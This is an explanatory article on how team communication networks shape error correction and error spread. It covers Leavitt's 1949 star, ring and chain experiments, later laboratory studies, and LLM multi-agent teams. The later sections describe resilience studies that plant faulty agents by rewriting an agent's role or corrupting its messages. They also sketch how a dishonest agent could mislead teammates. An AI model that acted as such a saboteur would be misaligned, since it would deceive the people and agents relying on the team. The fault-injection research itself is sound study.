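# How the communication structure of agent teams shapes error correction and error spread

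## What a communication network is, in a human group and in a team of AI agents

A communication network is the pattern of who can send messages to whom in a team. Psychologists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began experimenting with such networks in the late 1940s by controlling which members of a small group could pass notes to each other. The subject has become relevant again with teams of AI agents, in which several instances of a large language model (LLM), a program that reads and writes text, divide up a task and exchange messages about it. People and agents both make mistakes, and the network partly determines whether a teammate catches a mistake or the whole team adopts it.

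### Five managers, four networks

*Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (Leavitt, 1949), an MIT doctoral thesis, gives the example of five managers, A to E, who each run one department of a plant and need the production figures of all five departments at the end of the day. Their superintendent could order A, B, D and E to send their figures to C, who adds C's own and sends the full report back. This creates a star, a network in which one central member, the hub, is linked to every other member, and the others have no links to each other. Early studies call this network the wheel.

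The superintendent could instead tell each manager to exchange notes with two neighbours: A with B, B with C, and so on round to E with A. This makes a ring, called the circle in early studies. Removing the link between E and A turns the ring into a chain. If all five write to each other directly, the network is complete, or "all-channel" in the older literature. *Centrality in Social Networks* (Freeman, 1978) tabulates every possible two-way network of five points, and in 21 of them everyone can reach everyone else, directly or through others. But experimenters keep using the star, the ring, the chain and the complete network.

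The distance between two members is the smallest number of links a message must cross to get from one to the other. In the star, A is at distance 1 from C and distance 2 from B, D and E, because C has to relay A's messages to them. In the chain, a message from A to E crosses four links and passes through three other members.

| Network | Links | Number of links | Longest distance | Average distance | Centrality of each member |
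|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | C–A, C–B, C–D, C–E | 4 | 2 | 1.6 | C 8.0; the others 4.6 |
| Ring | A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–A | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | all 5.0 |
| Chain | A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E | 4 | 4 | 2.0 | C 6.7; B and D 5.7; A and E 4.0 |
| Complete | every pair | 10 | 1 | 1.0 | all 5.0 |

The last column uses centrality, a measure that the psychologist Alex Bavelas introduced in 1948 and Leavitt adopted for his experiment. A member's centrality is the sum of the distances from every member to every other member, divided by the sum of that member's own distances. In the star, C's distances add up to 4 and those of each outer member to 7, so the total is 4 + 4 × 7 = 32. C scores 32 ÷ 4 = 8.0, and each outer member scores 32 ÷ 7, or about 4.6. In the chain, the five members' sums are 10, 7, 6, 7 and 10, which total 40, so the middle member scores about 6.7 and each end member scores 4.0.

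These scores can only be compared within one group size. Each member of a six-person ring scores 6.0 because there are six people, and the end members of a seven-person chain score 5.3, more than anyone in a five-person ring. Leavitt addressed this by measuring how far each member's score falls below that of the most central member and adding up the gaps. The total is 13.6 for the star, 7.4 for the chain, and 0 for both the ring and the complete network.

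The tie between the ring and the complete network deserves some suspicion. Leavitt reasoned that if centrality drives behaviour, networks with equal scores should produce equal behaviour. Yet the complete network has twice as many links as the ring, and nobody in it depends on a relay. In the ring, half of all pairs can communicate only through somebody else, who may garble the message. Freeman divided centrality into three measures. Degree is the number of direct links a member has. Closeness, which descends from Bavelas's measure, reflects how short a member's distances to the others are. Betweenness counts how often a member sits on the shortest path between two others. It matters most for errors, since such a member can influence the group by "withholding or distorting information in transmission". The hub of the five-member star sits between all six pairs of outer members. The middle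 of the chain sits between four pairs, each member of the ring between one, and nobody in the complete network sits between anybody. All three of Freeman's measures still rank the star as the most centralized network and score the ring and the complete network equally at zero, because at the level of the whole network they compare how far one member stands out.

### What a channel is between AI agents

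In Leavitt's laboratory, a channel was a slot in a partition. In an LLM team, a channel exists from one agent to another when the first agent's output enters the second agent's context, the text the model reads before producing its next output. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes how each agent keeps a history that starts with the task description. The model reads the history and chooses an action, such as a web search. The action and its result are then added to the end of the history, and the cycle repeats. The model reads messages from other agents in the same way.

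Channels have a direction, so an orchestrator may read a worker's output without the worker seeing the orchestrator's reasoning. Messages also lose detail. A single agent has its whole history in one place, while members of a team have to condense what they know into messages, and if the sender leaves out a doubt, the receiver doesn't learn of it. Histories also have a maximum length, and the system cuts material when one grows past it, so an agent can receive a message and later lose it.

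The old distinction between the channels a team has and the channels it uses also applies to AI agents. Leavitt pointed out that a group with seven open links may solve its problem over four of them, or may run a ring as if it were a chain. In LLM teams, the program that runs the agents specifies a network, but the agents' messages may follow a different one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, built a tool that infers the network from the record of a run, because such records often do not state it. In one of their examples, a team is building a file-transfer program, and the reviewing agent asks for tests of interrupted transfers. The testing agent has access to that request through an existing link, but it writes tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepts them.

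### The usual arrangements of an LLM team

Four arrangements cover most of what designers build. A pipeline is a chain of agents that work one after another, usually with links that run forward only. For example, one agent might write a plan, the next the code and the third the tests. An orchestrator with workers is a star. The orchestrator divides the task among the workers, reads what they return and assembles the result, often over several rounds. A debate among peers is a complete network that operates in rounds. Every agent writes an answer, reads all the others' answers and then revises its own. A designer can also run separate agents that never see each other's work and combine their outputs at the end.

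Mixed structures are common. Kim and colleagues include a hybrid team, with an orchestrator and some direct links between workers. Many systems use a shared message pool that agents post to and read from. An agent also sends a message, in effect, when it changes a file that another agent later opens, even if no diagram of the team shows a link between them.

The diagram doesn't show what the members do with the messages, which also matters for errors. Kim and colleagues treat this as a separate part of the design, called the orchestration policy. It determines how the team combines outputs, whether an orchestrator may overrule a worker, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when the work stops. Two teams can have the same star structure but differ in whether the hub checks what it receives or just joins it together. Any comparison between a star and a ring of agents is therefore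 also a comparison between two policies, unless the experimenters hold the policy fixed.

### Words that change meaning from paper to paper

"Hierarchical" is the most inconsistently used term. Kim and colleagues use it for the policy of a team with a single orchestrator, which is a star network. Elsewhere it often means a tree, in which supervisors have their own supervisors and a worker's message may pass through several relays before it reaches the top. The word is more useful when reserved for networks with at least two levels of hubs.

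"Decentralized" also has more than one meaning. Kim and colleagues use it for teams in which every agent sends messages to every other. Liu and colleagues, following Guo and colleagues, sort teams into layered, centralized, decentralized and shared-message-pool types, so they classify a team in which everyone reads everyone's posts as a shared message pool rather than as decentralized. On Freeman's measures, a ring is exactly as decentralized as a complete network.

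Confusing the different meanings of "independent" can lead to serious mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' independent team, the final step joins the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In other designs, separate agents vote, so correct answers can outnumber a wrong one. In Leavitt's thesis, independence means a member's freedom to act without waiting for others. Statisticians call errors independent when they have no common cause. Agents that never exchange messages can easily make errors that do have a common cause, for instance because they are copies of one model and share its blind spots.

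Here, a team is centralized if its messages pass through a hub, and decentralized if its members message each other directly. A team is independent if its members do not communicate and their outputs are combined only at the end, though their errors may still have a common cause. A shared error is a mistake that several members make, and their agreement on it is not evidence that they are right.

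### Five outcomes that need separate names

To say that one network "works better" than another can mean at least five things.

Accuracy is how often the team's final result is right. Kim and colleagues define a team's error rate as the share of tasks it fails, and divide that by a single agent's error rate to get what they call task-level error amplification. If a single agent failed 40 tasks in 100 and a team failed 48, the ratio would be 1.2, meaning the team did worse than the single agent. They also estimate a separate measure, trace-level error amplification, from the text of the agents' runs. It concerns the extra work that coordination failures cause, so a team could do badly on it and still get most of its answers right.

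The managers' example shows a trade-off between speed and the number of messages. Suppose the job is finished when all five know the full result. Any network of five needs at least eight messages, four to bring the figures to one place and four to send the result out again. For *n* members the minimum is 2(*n* − 1). The star can do it with eight, but if C can write only one message at a time it needs five steps, one for the four reports to come in and four for the answers to go out. Leavitt calculated that the ring can finish in three steps, because neighbours can swap figures simultaneously, but it then uses 14 messages. Which network is more efficient therefore depends on whether one counts messages or steps.

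Communication in LLM teams adds model calls. If four agents work separately for up to five steps each, they make about 20 calls in total. Three rounds of debate raise the total to about 60, and three rounds under an orchestrator take about the same number, plus a few for the orchestrator. Agents also have more messages to read. In one round of debate among five agents, each agent's answer goes to the four others, which makes 20 deliveries, compared with eight for one round trip between an orchestrator and four workers.

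Finally, a team can be robust to faulty agents or to dishonest ones. A faulty agent makes mistakes unintentionally, and a team is robust to it if the team's result holds up when one member gets something wrong. A dishonest agent sends false messages to mislead others. It can tell different neighbours different things, time a lie to do the most harm, and stick to its story when a colleague objects. A majority vote may overrule an occasional mistake by any one member, but it protects much less against a dishonest member who can persuade the other voters first. Good results with faulty members are therefore weak evidence that a team can withstand dishonest ones.

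### Why corrections and errors travel on the same links

A team corrects an error when a member notices a wrong claim and replaces it before it determines the team's result. An error spreads when other members adopt one member's wrong claim. Both happen through messages that change what the receiver believes. A link doesn't filter out false claims, so any link that can carry a correction can also carry an error.

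Suppose that B's department made 310 units and that C, at the center of the star, copies this down as 370. C sends the wrong figure to everyone over its four links. Only B has anything to compare it with. If B reads the report closely, B can write to C, who can send a correction over the same links. Cutting E's link would have kept the wrong figure from E, but E would also have missed the rest of the report and the correction. Leavitt noticed that when the central member misreads something and passes on a wrong answer, the others are behaving sensibly in accepting it, but the records count one "real" error as several.

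In the ring, B's figure travels in both directions. D hears 370 from C but 310 from E, who got it from A. The conflict gives D a reason to ask about the figure. But D might instead believe C and tell E to change the number, in which case the link that could have exposed the mistake spreads it further. The outcome depends largely on how D handles the contradiction, which a diagram of the network cannot show.

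More links help a team correct an error only if another member has evidence against it. In the complete network, everyone gets B's figure directly from B, so C's slip stays with C unless C repeats it. But if B misreads the department's own ledger and sends out 370, all four colleagues have the wrong number after one step, and none of them can object because nobody else has seen the ledger.

One-way links are the exception to the symmetry, because they can pass errors forward but cannot carry objections back. In a forward-only pipeline, the third agent may notice that the first agent's plan was wrong and can repair its own part of the work, but it cannot tell the first agent, or the second, which is still relying on the plan. Independent agents do not spread errors to one another, but they also cannot correct one another, so any checking the team does has to happen when their outputs are combined.

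## Collecting scattered facts: what the laboratory networks of the 1950s and 1960s showed

In Leavitt's puzzle, as in the managers' production report, each group member starts with one piece of the answer and has to finish with all of it. Most later experimenters used this puzzle or a similar one, so much of what psychologists know about communication networks depends on its details.

### The puzzle and the table

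Each of the five members had a card with five of these six symbols: circle, triangle, asterisk, square, plus sign and diamond. Each card lacked a different symbol, so only one symbol appeared on all five. In the first problem, the missing symbols were the triangle, diamond, asterisk, circle and square, so the answer was the plus sign. A problem counted as solved when all five members knew the common symbol.

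Someone who knows four of the cards can rule out four symbols but still has two candidates left, so nobody can be sure of the answer without information from everyone. Each wrong answer is missing from exactly one card, so if a false answer spreads through the group, only the member holding that card has proof against it.

The five members sat at a circular table, separated by partitions. Neighbours passed message cards to each other through slots, and members who were not neighbours exchanged them through a five-layered box in the middle of the table. The experimenter could create any network by blocking slots. Each member's cards matched the colour of their booth, so the receiver always knew who had written a message. A member with an answer threw one of six switches, which turned on a light in the observer's room. The trial ended once all five members had thrown a switch, whether or not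 their answers agreed.

Leavitt tested the ring, the chain, the star and a network called the Y, in which C is linked to A, B and D, and D is also linked to E. The Y is more centralized than the chain but less than the star. He did not test the complete network. The participants were 100 MIT undergraduates in 20 groups of five, with five groups in each network. Each group did 15 problems in one session of about 50 minutes and was told that it was competing with other teams for the shortest time.

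### The best possible scores

Every network that connects all the members has the same minimum number of messages for everyone to learn the answer: 2(*n* − 1), or eight for a group of five. Before any member can know the answer, each of the other four must have sent a message, so the first member to know it needs at least four messages to have been sent. Each message has only one receiver, so the other four must then receive at least one more each. The minimum number of messages therefore gives no reason to prefer one network over another.

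Time does give a reason. In one step, a member can write one message and also receive messages from others. At the start only A knows what is on A's card. After one step at most two people can know it, after two steps at most four, and after three steps at most eight. A group of five therefore needs at least three steps, and the ring can manage it in three:

1. D and E swap what they know, B and C do the same, and A writes to E.
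2. C and D swap, A and B swap, and E writes to A, who now knows about all five cards.
3. D and E swap again, B and C swap again, and everyone has the answer.

These steps take 5, 5 and 4 messages, for the total of 14. The star needs five steps, so Leavitt expected the ring to be the fastest network.

### Speed and messages

The ring was slower than the star. The table gives averages for the five groups in each network. A difference is significant at the 1% level if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 1% of the time.

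| Average per group | Ring | Chain | Y | Star | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct trial (seconds) | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 | ring–star (1%), ring–Y (5%) |
| Fewest messages in a correct trial | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 | ring–star (1%), ring–Y (1%), ring–chain (2%), chain–star (5%) |
| Errors, all 15 trials | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 | ring–Y (2%) |
| Errors, last 8 trials | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 | none reported |
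| Errors never corrected | 6.4 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | none |
| Trials that ended with an error | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | none |
| Confidence at the end (out of 5) | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.8 | none, though ring–star came close |
| Enjoyment of own job (out of 100) | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 | ring–star (2%) |

The gap between 50.4 and 32.0 seconds is fairly convincing despite the small number of groups. The five star groups all had best times of 41 seconds or less, and the five ring groups all had best times of 44 seconds or more. If the network made no difference, the two sets of times would fail to overlap, in either direction, only 2 times in 252.

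The fastest trial was the only measure of speed that differed significantly between networks. Times varied a lot within each network. On the last problem, the chain groups that got it right took from 28 to 220 seconds. Much of the time went on writing and passing cards, which takes about as long in any network, and Leavitt concluded that he had not really tested the networks for differences in speed.

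Some of the star's advantage may also come from a shortcut that made writing faster. Many members realized that they could write down the one symbol they lacked instead of the five they had. At least one member did this in four of the five star groups, but in only two of the five ring groups. All five members adopted the shortcut in both of those ring groups, but in only one of the four star groups. One member of a star group who suggested it was ordered not to use it.

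The step count failed as a prediction partly because a step is a poor unit of time. It treats working out an answer from five cards as equal to copying one symbol, and it assumes that C sends one message at a time. Some members wrote several messages before sending any, then passed two at once, one with each hand. If C sends the answers in pairs, the star needs three steps instead of five, the same as the ring. The prediction also failed because the ring's three-step schedule requires coordination that no ring group achieved. Ring members mostly said they kept sending messages until they received an answer or could work one out.

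The message counts also show this. All five star groups completed at least one trial with the minimum of eight messages. The ring groups' best trials took between 16 and 27 messages. Even 16 is twice as many as a ring group needed, and more than the 14 that the fast schedule requires.

### Errors and corrections

Leavitt counted an error whenever a member threw a wrong switch, even if the member later changed it. Errors that remained at the end of the trial were final errors. Ring groups made the most errors of both kinds, but only the difference between the ring and the Y in total errors was significant. Ring groups ended an average of 3.4 of their 15 trials with at least one member wrong, compared with 1.2 for star groups, so about 77% of ring trials and 92% of star trials were fully correct. That would be a large difference in accuracy, but with five groups in each network it could easily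 be due to chance.

The thesis's own figures also contradict its claim that ring groups corrected a greater proportion of their errors than groups in any other network. It correctly gives the ring's proportion as 61.4% (10.2 of 16.6 errors), but the same calculation gives about 78% for the star (7.6 of 9.8), 38% for the Y and 37% for the chain.

One unusual group accounts for much of the star's total errors. Its outer members had started sending only the symbol missing from their cards, and the central member mistook these messages for answers, threw the matching switch, and passed the symbol on to the others as the solution. Every such answer was wrong because the common symbol had to be on everyone's card, and the member who had sent the symbol held a card that showed the answer was wrong. The misunderstanding lasted for a few trials.

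The five star groups made 49 errors, and one group, presumably the unusual one, made 34 of them. Leavitt printed only averages, medians and ranges, so nobody can remove that group and recalculate the exact share of errors corrected. The other four groups made 15 errors. If the unusual group also had the most final errors (seven), the other four corrected 11 of their 15, or 73%. If a different star group had the seven, the four corrected fewer than half. The figures therefore don't show whether ring or star groups were better at correcting their own errors.

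The messages are better evidence for the ring. Leavitt looked for notes showing that a member had recognized an answer as impossible, usually because the symbol was not on the member's own card. Ring groups sent 4.8 of these on average, against 1.0 in both the chain and the star. Ring groups also made more errors, but they still sent about three times as many of these notes per error. Leavitt thought that outer members of a centralized network come to see their job as sending information and waiting, so they accept whatever answer arrives. Members of a ring have more than one source and can compare them. This explanation is plausible, but Leavitt listed self-correction only among the differences that may exist between networks.

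Members' confidence roughly matched their groups' results. Ring members were the least sure that their group had got the answers right, and their groups made more errors. Yet they enjoyed their jobs more than star members did, with average ratings of 65.6 and 46.7, so high satisfaction in a network does not show that its answers are correct. The star's average was low because its outer positions averaged between 20 and 42.5, while the central members rated their job at 97.

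### Time spent getting organized

Star groups usually had a stable routine by the fourth or fifth problem. The outer members reported to C, and C sent out the answer. The Y took a little longer and the chain longer still, while ring groups never settled on a consistent routine in 15 problems. Most ring members said, when asked how their group could improve, that it should plan or organize itself. Yet ring groups sent the fewest messages about organization, an average of 3.0 compared with 9.0 in star groups.

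This suggests that a network could affect speed in two ways. It could limit how fast even a well-organized group can work, or make it harder for the group to become organized. To separate these effects, Guetzkow and Simon (1955), in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, compared the star, the ring and the complete network. Shane (1976), in *A simulation study of one and two level hierarchical communication networks*, reports that star groups solved problems fastest overall, followed by the complete network and then the ring, but that the differences were not significant among groups that had reached a stable organization. On this view, the ring was slow because its members took longer to agree on a routine.

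Marvin Shaw, a psychologist who ran many network experiments, objected that this evidence only showed a correlation between organization and efficiency. A 1958 experiment by Schein strengthens the objection, because its groups became efficient before they became organized, even though the two were perfectly correlated by the end. Selection is another problem, because a ring group that manages to organize itself may have unusually able members. If so, comparing only organized groups makes the ring look better than it is.

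A more direct test is to change a group's network partway through. In *The effects of changes in patterns of communication*, Cohen (1959) moved some groups from a star to a ring after 30 problems and others from a ring to a star, then compared them over the next 30 problems with groups that had kept the same network. Groups that moved to a ring had the same links as groups that had always worked in one, so any consistent difference between them had to come from what they had learned earlier. In a later experiment of this kind, past experience mattered, as predicted, and leadership was more continuous across the change when groups could hold elections.

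In an LLM team, the designer usually writes the roles and the order of work into the agents' instructions. If Guetzkow and Simon were right, this should remove much of the ring's disadvantage, because the agents don't have to find a routine by trial and error. The star's lead over the ring among MIT students would then be a poor guide to which network an LLM team should use, because those students had to find their own routine and the star helped them most with that.

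### Simple and complex problems

By the early 1960s the results had begun to conflict. Shaw had found that four-person ring groups were slightly faster than four-person star groups, the opposite of Leavitt's result. Robert Glaser and Murray Glanzer wrote in their 1961 review that researchers had studied the area "not only exhaustively but to exhaustion". In a 1964 review, Shaw tried to make sense of the findings, and the type of task turned out to matter.

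In these studies, a simple task requires members to collect and compare facts, as in the symbol puzzle. A complex task also requires them to calculate something. In one example, a company is moving 12 desks, 48 chairs and 12 typewriters to a new building. One truck can carry 3 desks, 25 chairs or 12 typewriters, and the group has to work out how many truckloads the company needs. Three members each start with two of the six numbers. The desks take four loads, the typewriters one and the chairs just under two, so the answer is seven.

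Shane reprints a list by the sociologist Robert Burgess of 18 publications from 1951 to 1964, with the fastest network in each. On simple tasks, the star was fastest in seven of 13 comparisons and the complete network in three, with no significant difference in the other three. On complex tasks, however, the complete network was fastest in six of ten comparisons and the star in one, with no significant difference in the other three.

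Shaw explained the reversal with two concepts. Independence, the freedom to act without waiting for others, is greater for members with more links. Saturation is the load that messages and other demands place on a position. With the symbol puzzle, a central member reads four short reports and makes an easy comparison. With a calculation, the same member has to answer questions, keep track of the numbers and do the arithmetic while the others wait. Saturation then cancels out the advantage of having all the information in one place. Designers of LLM teams worry that orchestrators will be overloaded in the same way.

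Leavitt had suggested something similar in 1949. He thought that genuine mistakes, as opposed to copied ones, might come from "over-information", which would affect whoever had to combine many messages under time pressure. He couldn't test this because his records counted both kinds of mistake together.

The pattern in Burgess's list is clear enough to take seriously, but it is weaker evidence than 23 independent results would be. Four of the six complex comparisons that favour the complete network come from Shaw and colleagues, and the other two are conditions of a single study by Lawson. One of the three simple comparisons that favour the complete network, by Guetzkow and Dill, did not include a star. The count also gives small and large experiments equal weight. Shane judged that indices like saturation and independence had not satisfactorily explained the differences in performance. They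 sensibly describe why a hub might slow down, but not how difficult a task has to be before the complete network outperforms the star.

### Practice and rewards

All these experiments were short. Leavitt's groups did 15 problems, and almost no other study went beyond 60. In experiments of 60 problems, Cohen, Bennis and Wolkon found that groups in both the ring and the star kept improving for much longer than they had expected from earlier studies. The differences between networks may therefore exist mostly while groups are still new to the task.

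Burgess tested this in 1968. He had groups of four work through 800 problems in a star or a ring, and added rewards and penalties, which most earlier experiments lacked. According to Shane, both networks eventually reached similar steady rates of work. Star groups did so sooner, after roughly 200 to 300 problems. The figure for the ring is less certain, since Shane gives 500 to 600 problems in one chapter and just over 300 in another.

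The weakest part of this evidence is where it places the start of the steady state. Burgess found that performance followed a power function, *Y* = *AX*<sup>*B*</sup>, where *Y* is the number of messages needed for a solution, *X* is the number of the problem, and *A* and *B* are constants. When *B* is negative, every doubling of practice reduces *Y* by the same proportion. Improvement becomes very slow but never stops, so the curve has no natural point at which learning ends. Burgess identified the start of the steady state by looking for a kink in data plotted on logarithmic paper, a method that Shane called somewhat suspect. The main finding, that the gap became small with practice, still holds, but the exact number of problems this takes is in doubt.

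Shane then built a computer simulation of four-member groups in a ring and in a complete network, and ran each network six times for 800 problems. The simulated members began by choosing messages and receivers largely at random, and became more likely to repeat a choice when a solution took less time than the previous one. Their first solutions took about 18 to 23 rounds of messages, although three rounds were enough. Both networks eventually performed about equally well, but the complete network reached that level after fewer problems. This agrees with Burgess but adds little independent support, because Shane programmed the members to learn from success. The simulation shows that this kind of learning is enough to close the gap between the networks, but real groups might close it in another way.

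Burgess changed both practice and rewards, and other studies help a little to separate their effects. In Lawson's short experiments, the ring came last on the simple task and the star came last on the complex task, both with and without rewards, so rewards alone did not remove the differences. But the choice of what to reward can matter a great deal. Leavitt mentions an unpublished experiment with Smith in which groups worked to save messages instead of time, and ring and chain groups solved the puzzle with the fewest messages possible. The original ring groups' 19.6 messages therefore resulted as much from working for speed as from the ring.

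Even after long practice, groups may also not all settle on the same efficient routine. *Subject Performance in Two Six-Man Communication Network Experiments* reports behaviour that led its author to question the idea of "optimal organizational behavior", even on a task this simple. According to Shane, many participants in Cohen's experiments did not fully understand which network they were in or their role in it.

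### How much five groups per network can establish

There is good evidence that inexperienced groups that have to collect facts and make an easy comparison work faster in a star than in a ring, at least at their best, and need far fewer messages. Several later studies also found the star fastest on simple tasks. This advantage in speed doesn't extend to groups that have already worked through hundreds of problems, or to tasks that involve calculation, where the complete network more often did better.

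The evidence on accuracy is much thinner. Leavitt compared four networks on dozens of measures, and with that many comparisons a few differences will look significant by chance. The only significant difference in errors was between the ring and the Y in total errors, which include wrong answers that members later corrected. None of the differences in final errors was significant. One confused central member raised the star's average from about 4 errors per group to almost 10. Five groups are too few to show how often such a person ends up in the centre, which we would need to know to judge how risky a star is.

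The symbol puzzle also tested only mistakes in reading, copying and combining facts. All five cards were true and could be described unambiguously, and for every wrong answer one member of the group had a card that disproved it. Groups outside the laboratory often have to work with facts that are hard to put into words. In an experiment that Cohen describes, Smith created this difficulty by having groups compare solid-coloured marbles and then switching to mottled ones.

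## Noticing and repairing errors: second routes and two-way channels

When a group has no agreed names for things, a message can arrive exactly as written and still mislead its reader. This ambiguity about what words refer to is called "coding noise". In *Coding Noise in a Task-Oriented Group*, Macy, Christie and Luce (1953) studied whether groups in different networks learn to repair the errors it causes.

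### Marbles that were hard to name

The task was a version of Leavitt's puzzle with marbles in place of symbols. For the first 15 trials the marbles had plain colours. At trial 16 the experimenters switched to mottled ones, and members had to make up descriptions for them. Errors rose sharply in every network. Ring groups then learned to remove these errors, while star and chain groups did not.

Suppose A describes a marble as "greenish", but C, at the centre of the star, thinks of the same marble as grey. C matches A's word to a different marble and announces a wrong answer. If the group had been working with symbols, one member would have had proof that the answer was wrong. But because the marbles are mottled, that member may find one that could fit the description and accept the answer, so the ambiguity that caused the error also makes it hard to notice.

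In the ring, A's description travels in both directions. B and E compare it with their own marbles and pass it on, perhaps in their own words. If C hears that A has a grey marble and D hears that A has a green one, they will see that something is wrong when they next exchange notes, and each can query the neighbour who supplied the description. Once they have resolved the discrepancy, the group has a name to use in later trials.

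Macy, Christie and Luce proposed two conditions for this sort of repair. The same information must reach a member by two routes, so that a mismatch reveals the error, and channels must run both ways, so that the receiver can ask what the sender meant. The star and the chain lack second routes because they have only one path between any two members. A ring is a chain with one more link, between its ends, so comparing the two is a fairly clean test of the first condition. But all three networks have two-way channels, so the main experiment cannot show whether a group needs them.

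The follow-up tests separately varied whether groups were warned of errors and whether they had two-way channels. In the pinwheel, every channel runs one way, so a member who spots a mismatch cannot question the sender directly. Another test kept the star's two-way channels and gave groups feedback about their errors, a warning that the star otherwise lacks. A warning and two-way channels may still not be enough, because the group must also work out which description caused the error, and in a star only the central member can compare them all.

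Macy, Christie and Luce warned that they had only four groups in each condition. Even if the network made no difference, all four groups in one of two networks would outperform all four in the other 2 times in 70. Differences in routine could also explain the main result. Leavitt's star groups soon settled into a routine, while his ring groups never did, so by trial 16 a star group may have stopped discussing how to work and carried on as before when the marbles changed. Leavitt's observation that ring members sent more notes rejecting impossible answers fits either explanation.

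### Noise on a telephone line

Errors can also arise when messages are transmitted. In *Language and Communication*, the psychologist George Miller (1951) describes an experiment he ran with Heise on groups of three people. The members of each group sat in separate rooms with microphones and earphones. Heise and Miller connected them in five different networks and added white noise, a steady hiss, to the lines. The group had to correct the resulting errors before it could go on.

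One task was to rebuild a list of 25 one-syllable words. Each member held some of the pairs of neighbouring words. One member said the first word, the others passed it along until it reached whoever held the pair that began with it, and that person introduced the next word. Members could say only the test words, so they could not ask questions and could show doubt only by pausing or repeating a word.

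When speech was clearly louder than the noise, groups in all five networks needed close to the minimum number of words. When the noise was much louder than the speech, the networks differed widely in words spoken and time taken, and the complete network performed best. Miller attributed this to secondary information, his term for knowledge of who knows what. A speaker who hears a colleague repeat a word correctly knows it arrived. In the complete network, everybody hears every repetition and can catch a mistake immediately. In a one-way ring, a speaker cannot hear the listener repeat the word, and nobody can tell who introduced an error.

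This is good support for two-way channels, and it shows that a return channel can help even when it carries no questions. But repetition only fixes damage in transit. It will eventually get "asterisk" across a bad line, but it won't help a reader who has matched "greenish" to the wrong marble.

A second task fits the two conditions less well. Heise and Miller scattered the words of a 25-word sentence among the three members, who had to put them back in order. Under heavy noise, the complete network now did badly, and a network with one central member, which has only one route between its outer members, resisted best. Two people can see from a mismatch that they disagree, but someone still has to decide which of them is right. Miller concluded, with the caution "if these data are correct", that a leader helps when the problem requires more complex decisions.

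In a third task, members made as many words as they could from the letters of a given word, and a word counted once for each of the three papers it appeared on. Noise lowered the totals, but no network was less affected than another. A member who missed a word lost the group a point or two and delayed nobody, so knowing who had heard what mattered much less.

### Mistakes planted in LLM teams

Both conditions have counterparts in LLM teams, where an agent may or may not have a second source for what it reads, and may or may not be able to send an objection back. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in six existing systems, two for each of three structures, and measured how much the results worsened. In their linear systems, work passes one way along a chain. In their flat systems, agents message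 each other in both directions. In their hierarchical systems, a higher-level agent oversees others that also message each other. This conflicts with the paper's formal definition of a hierarchy, a strict tree in which the lower agents could not talk to each other.

The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous sentences to translate, and 80 judgments about which of two chatbot answers was better. In each run one agent was faulty, and the others did not know this. Two methods were used to create the faults. AutoTransform rewrote the agent's role description so that it would make hard-to-spot errors. AutoInject intercepted the agent's messages and by default replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences in each message with wrong ones.

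Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by 5.5 points in the hierarchical systems, 10.5 in the flat ones and 23.7 in the linear ones. Huang and colleagues report these point differences as percentages. Relative to scores without planted errors, the losses were about 9%, 17% and 39%. The order was the same for both methods and both underlying models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

The chain came last, as the two-way condition would predict, but that condition does not explain why the hierarchical systems led. Huang and colleagues attribute their lead to the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of an answer from agents that have worked on the same subtask. These versions provide a different kind of second route from the ring's. Each marble description had one owner, so a second route had to be a second path for the same message. An LLM agent can usually read the whole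 problem, so a second attempt at it can expose a mistake even in a network without loops. As with people, somebody needs two things to compare, but the network that provides them can have a different shape.

The ranking itself rests on very few systems. Two of the six, Self-collaboration and SPP, only write code. On the other three tasks, therefore, "linear" means MetaGPT alone and "flat" means Camel alone. Camel consists of two agents, which leaves no room for a second path between them. On code, the one task that all six systems did, the results for GPT-3.5 with altered messages were:

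| System | Structure | Agents | Score without planted errors | Score with altered messages | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-collaboration | linear | 3 | 76.2 | 40.9 | 35.3 |
| Camel | flat | 2 | 62.2 | 29.3 | 32.9 |
| SPP | flat | 2 to 5 | 65.2 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| MetaGPT | linear | 5 | 50.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 |
| AgentVerse | hierarchical | 4 | 72.6 | 49.4 | 23.2 |
| MAD | hierarchical | 3 | 62.2 | 53.7 | 8.5 |

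AgentVerse started with a higher score than MetaGPT and lost the same number of points. Most of the hierarchical systems' lead on this task comes from MAD, in which two debaters argue and a judge decides. The faulty agent in MAD was one of the debaters, so an intact opponent could contradict it, whereas in Self-collaboration the faulty agent was the only coder. The flat systems did no better than the linear ones on this task, losing about 32 points on average compared with 29.

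Tools also affect how well a team corrects errors. When the planted mistakes were syntax errors, Self-collaboration dropped only from 76.2 to 75.6, because it runs its code through a compiler, a program that rejects code with invalid syntax. MetaGPT, which has the same linear structure, fell to 29.3. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) notes that these experiments used a lighter, strictly linear adaptation of MetaGPT, and that tests of linear workflows often include no later step that could correct an error. The lack of such a step may explain part of the chain's loss.

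Huang and colleagues also ran a better-matched comparison on the arithmetic questions, with four agents in both a star and a complete network. The star's score fell from 36 to 30 with a transformed agent and to 28 with altered messages, while the complete network's fell from 28 to 20 and 16, respectively. On a 50-question test, the star lost three and four questions, and the complete network lost four and six. The direction agrees with the main result, but a difference of one or two questions is very weak evidence.

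With another model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, the hierarchical systems again lost the fewest points. The ranking of the other two structures depended on the method; under AutoInject, the flat systems lost 40.2 points and the linear ones 35.1. Having an agent that compares several answers therefore helped fairly consistently across these tests, but two-way discussion did not consistently beat a one-way chain.

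### Telling agents to object, and adding an inspector

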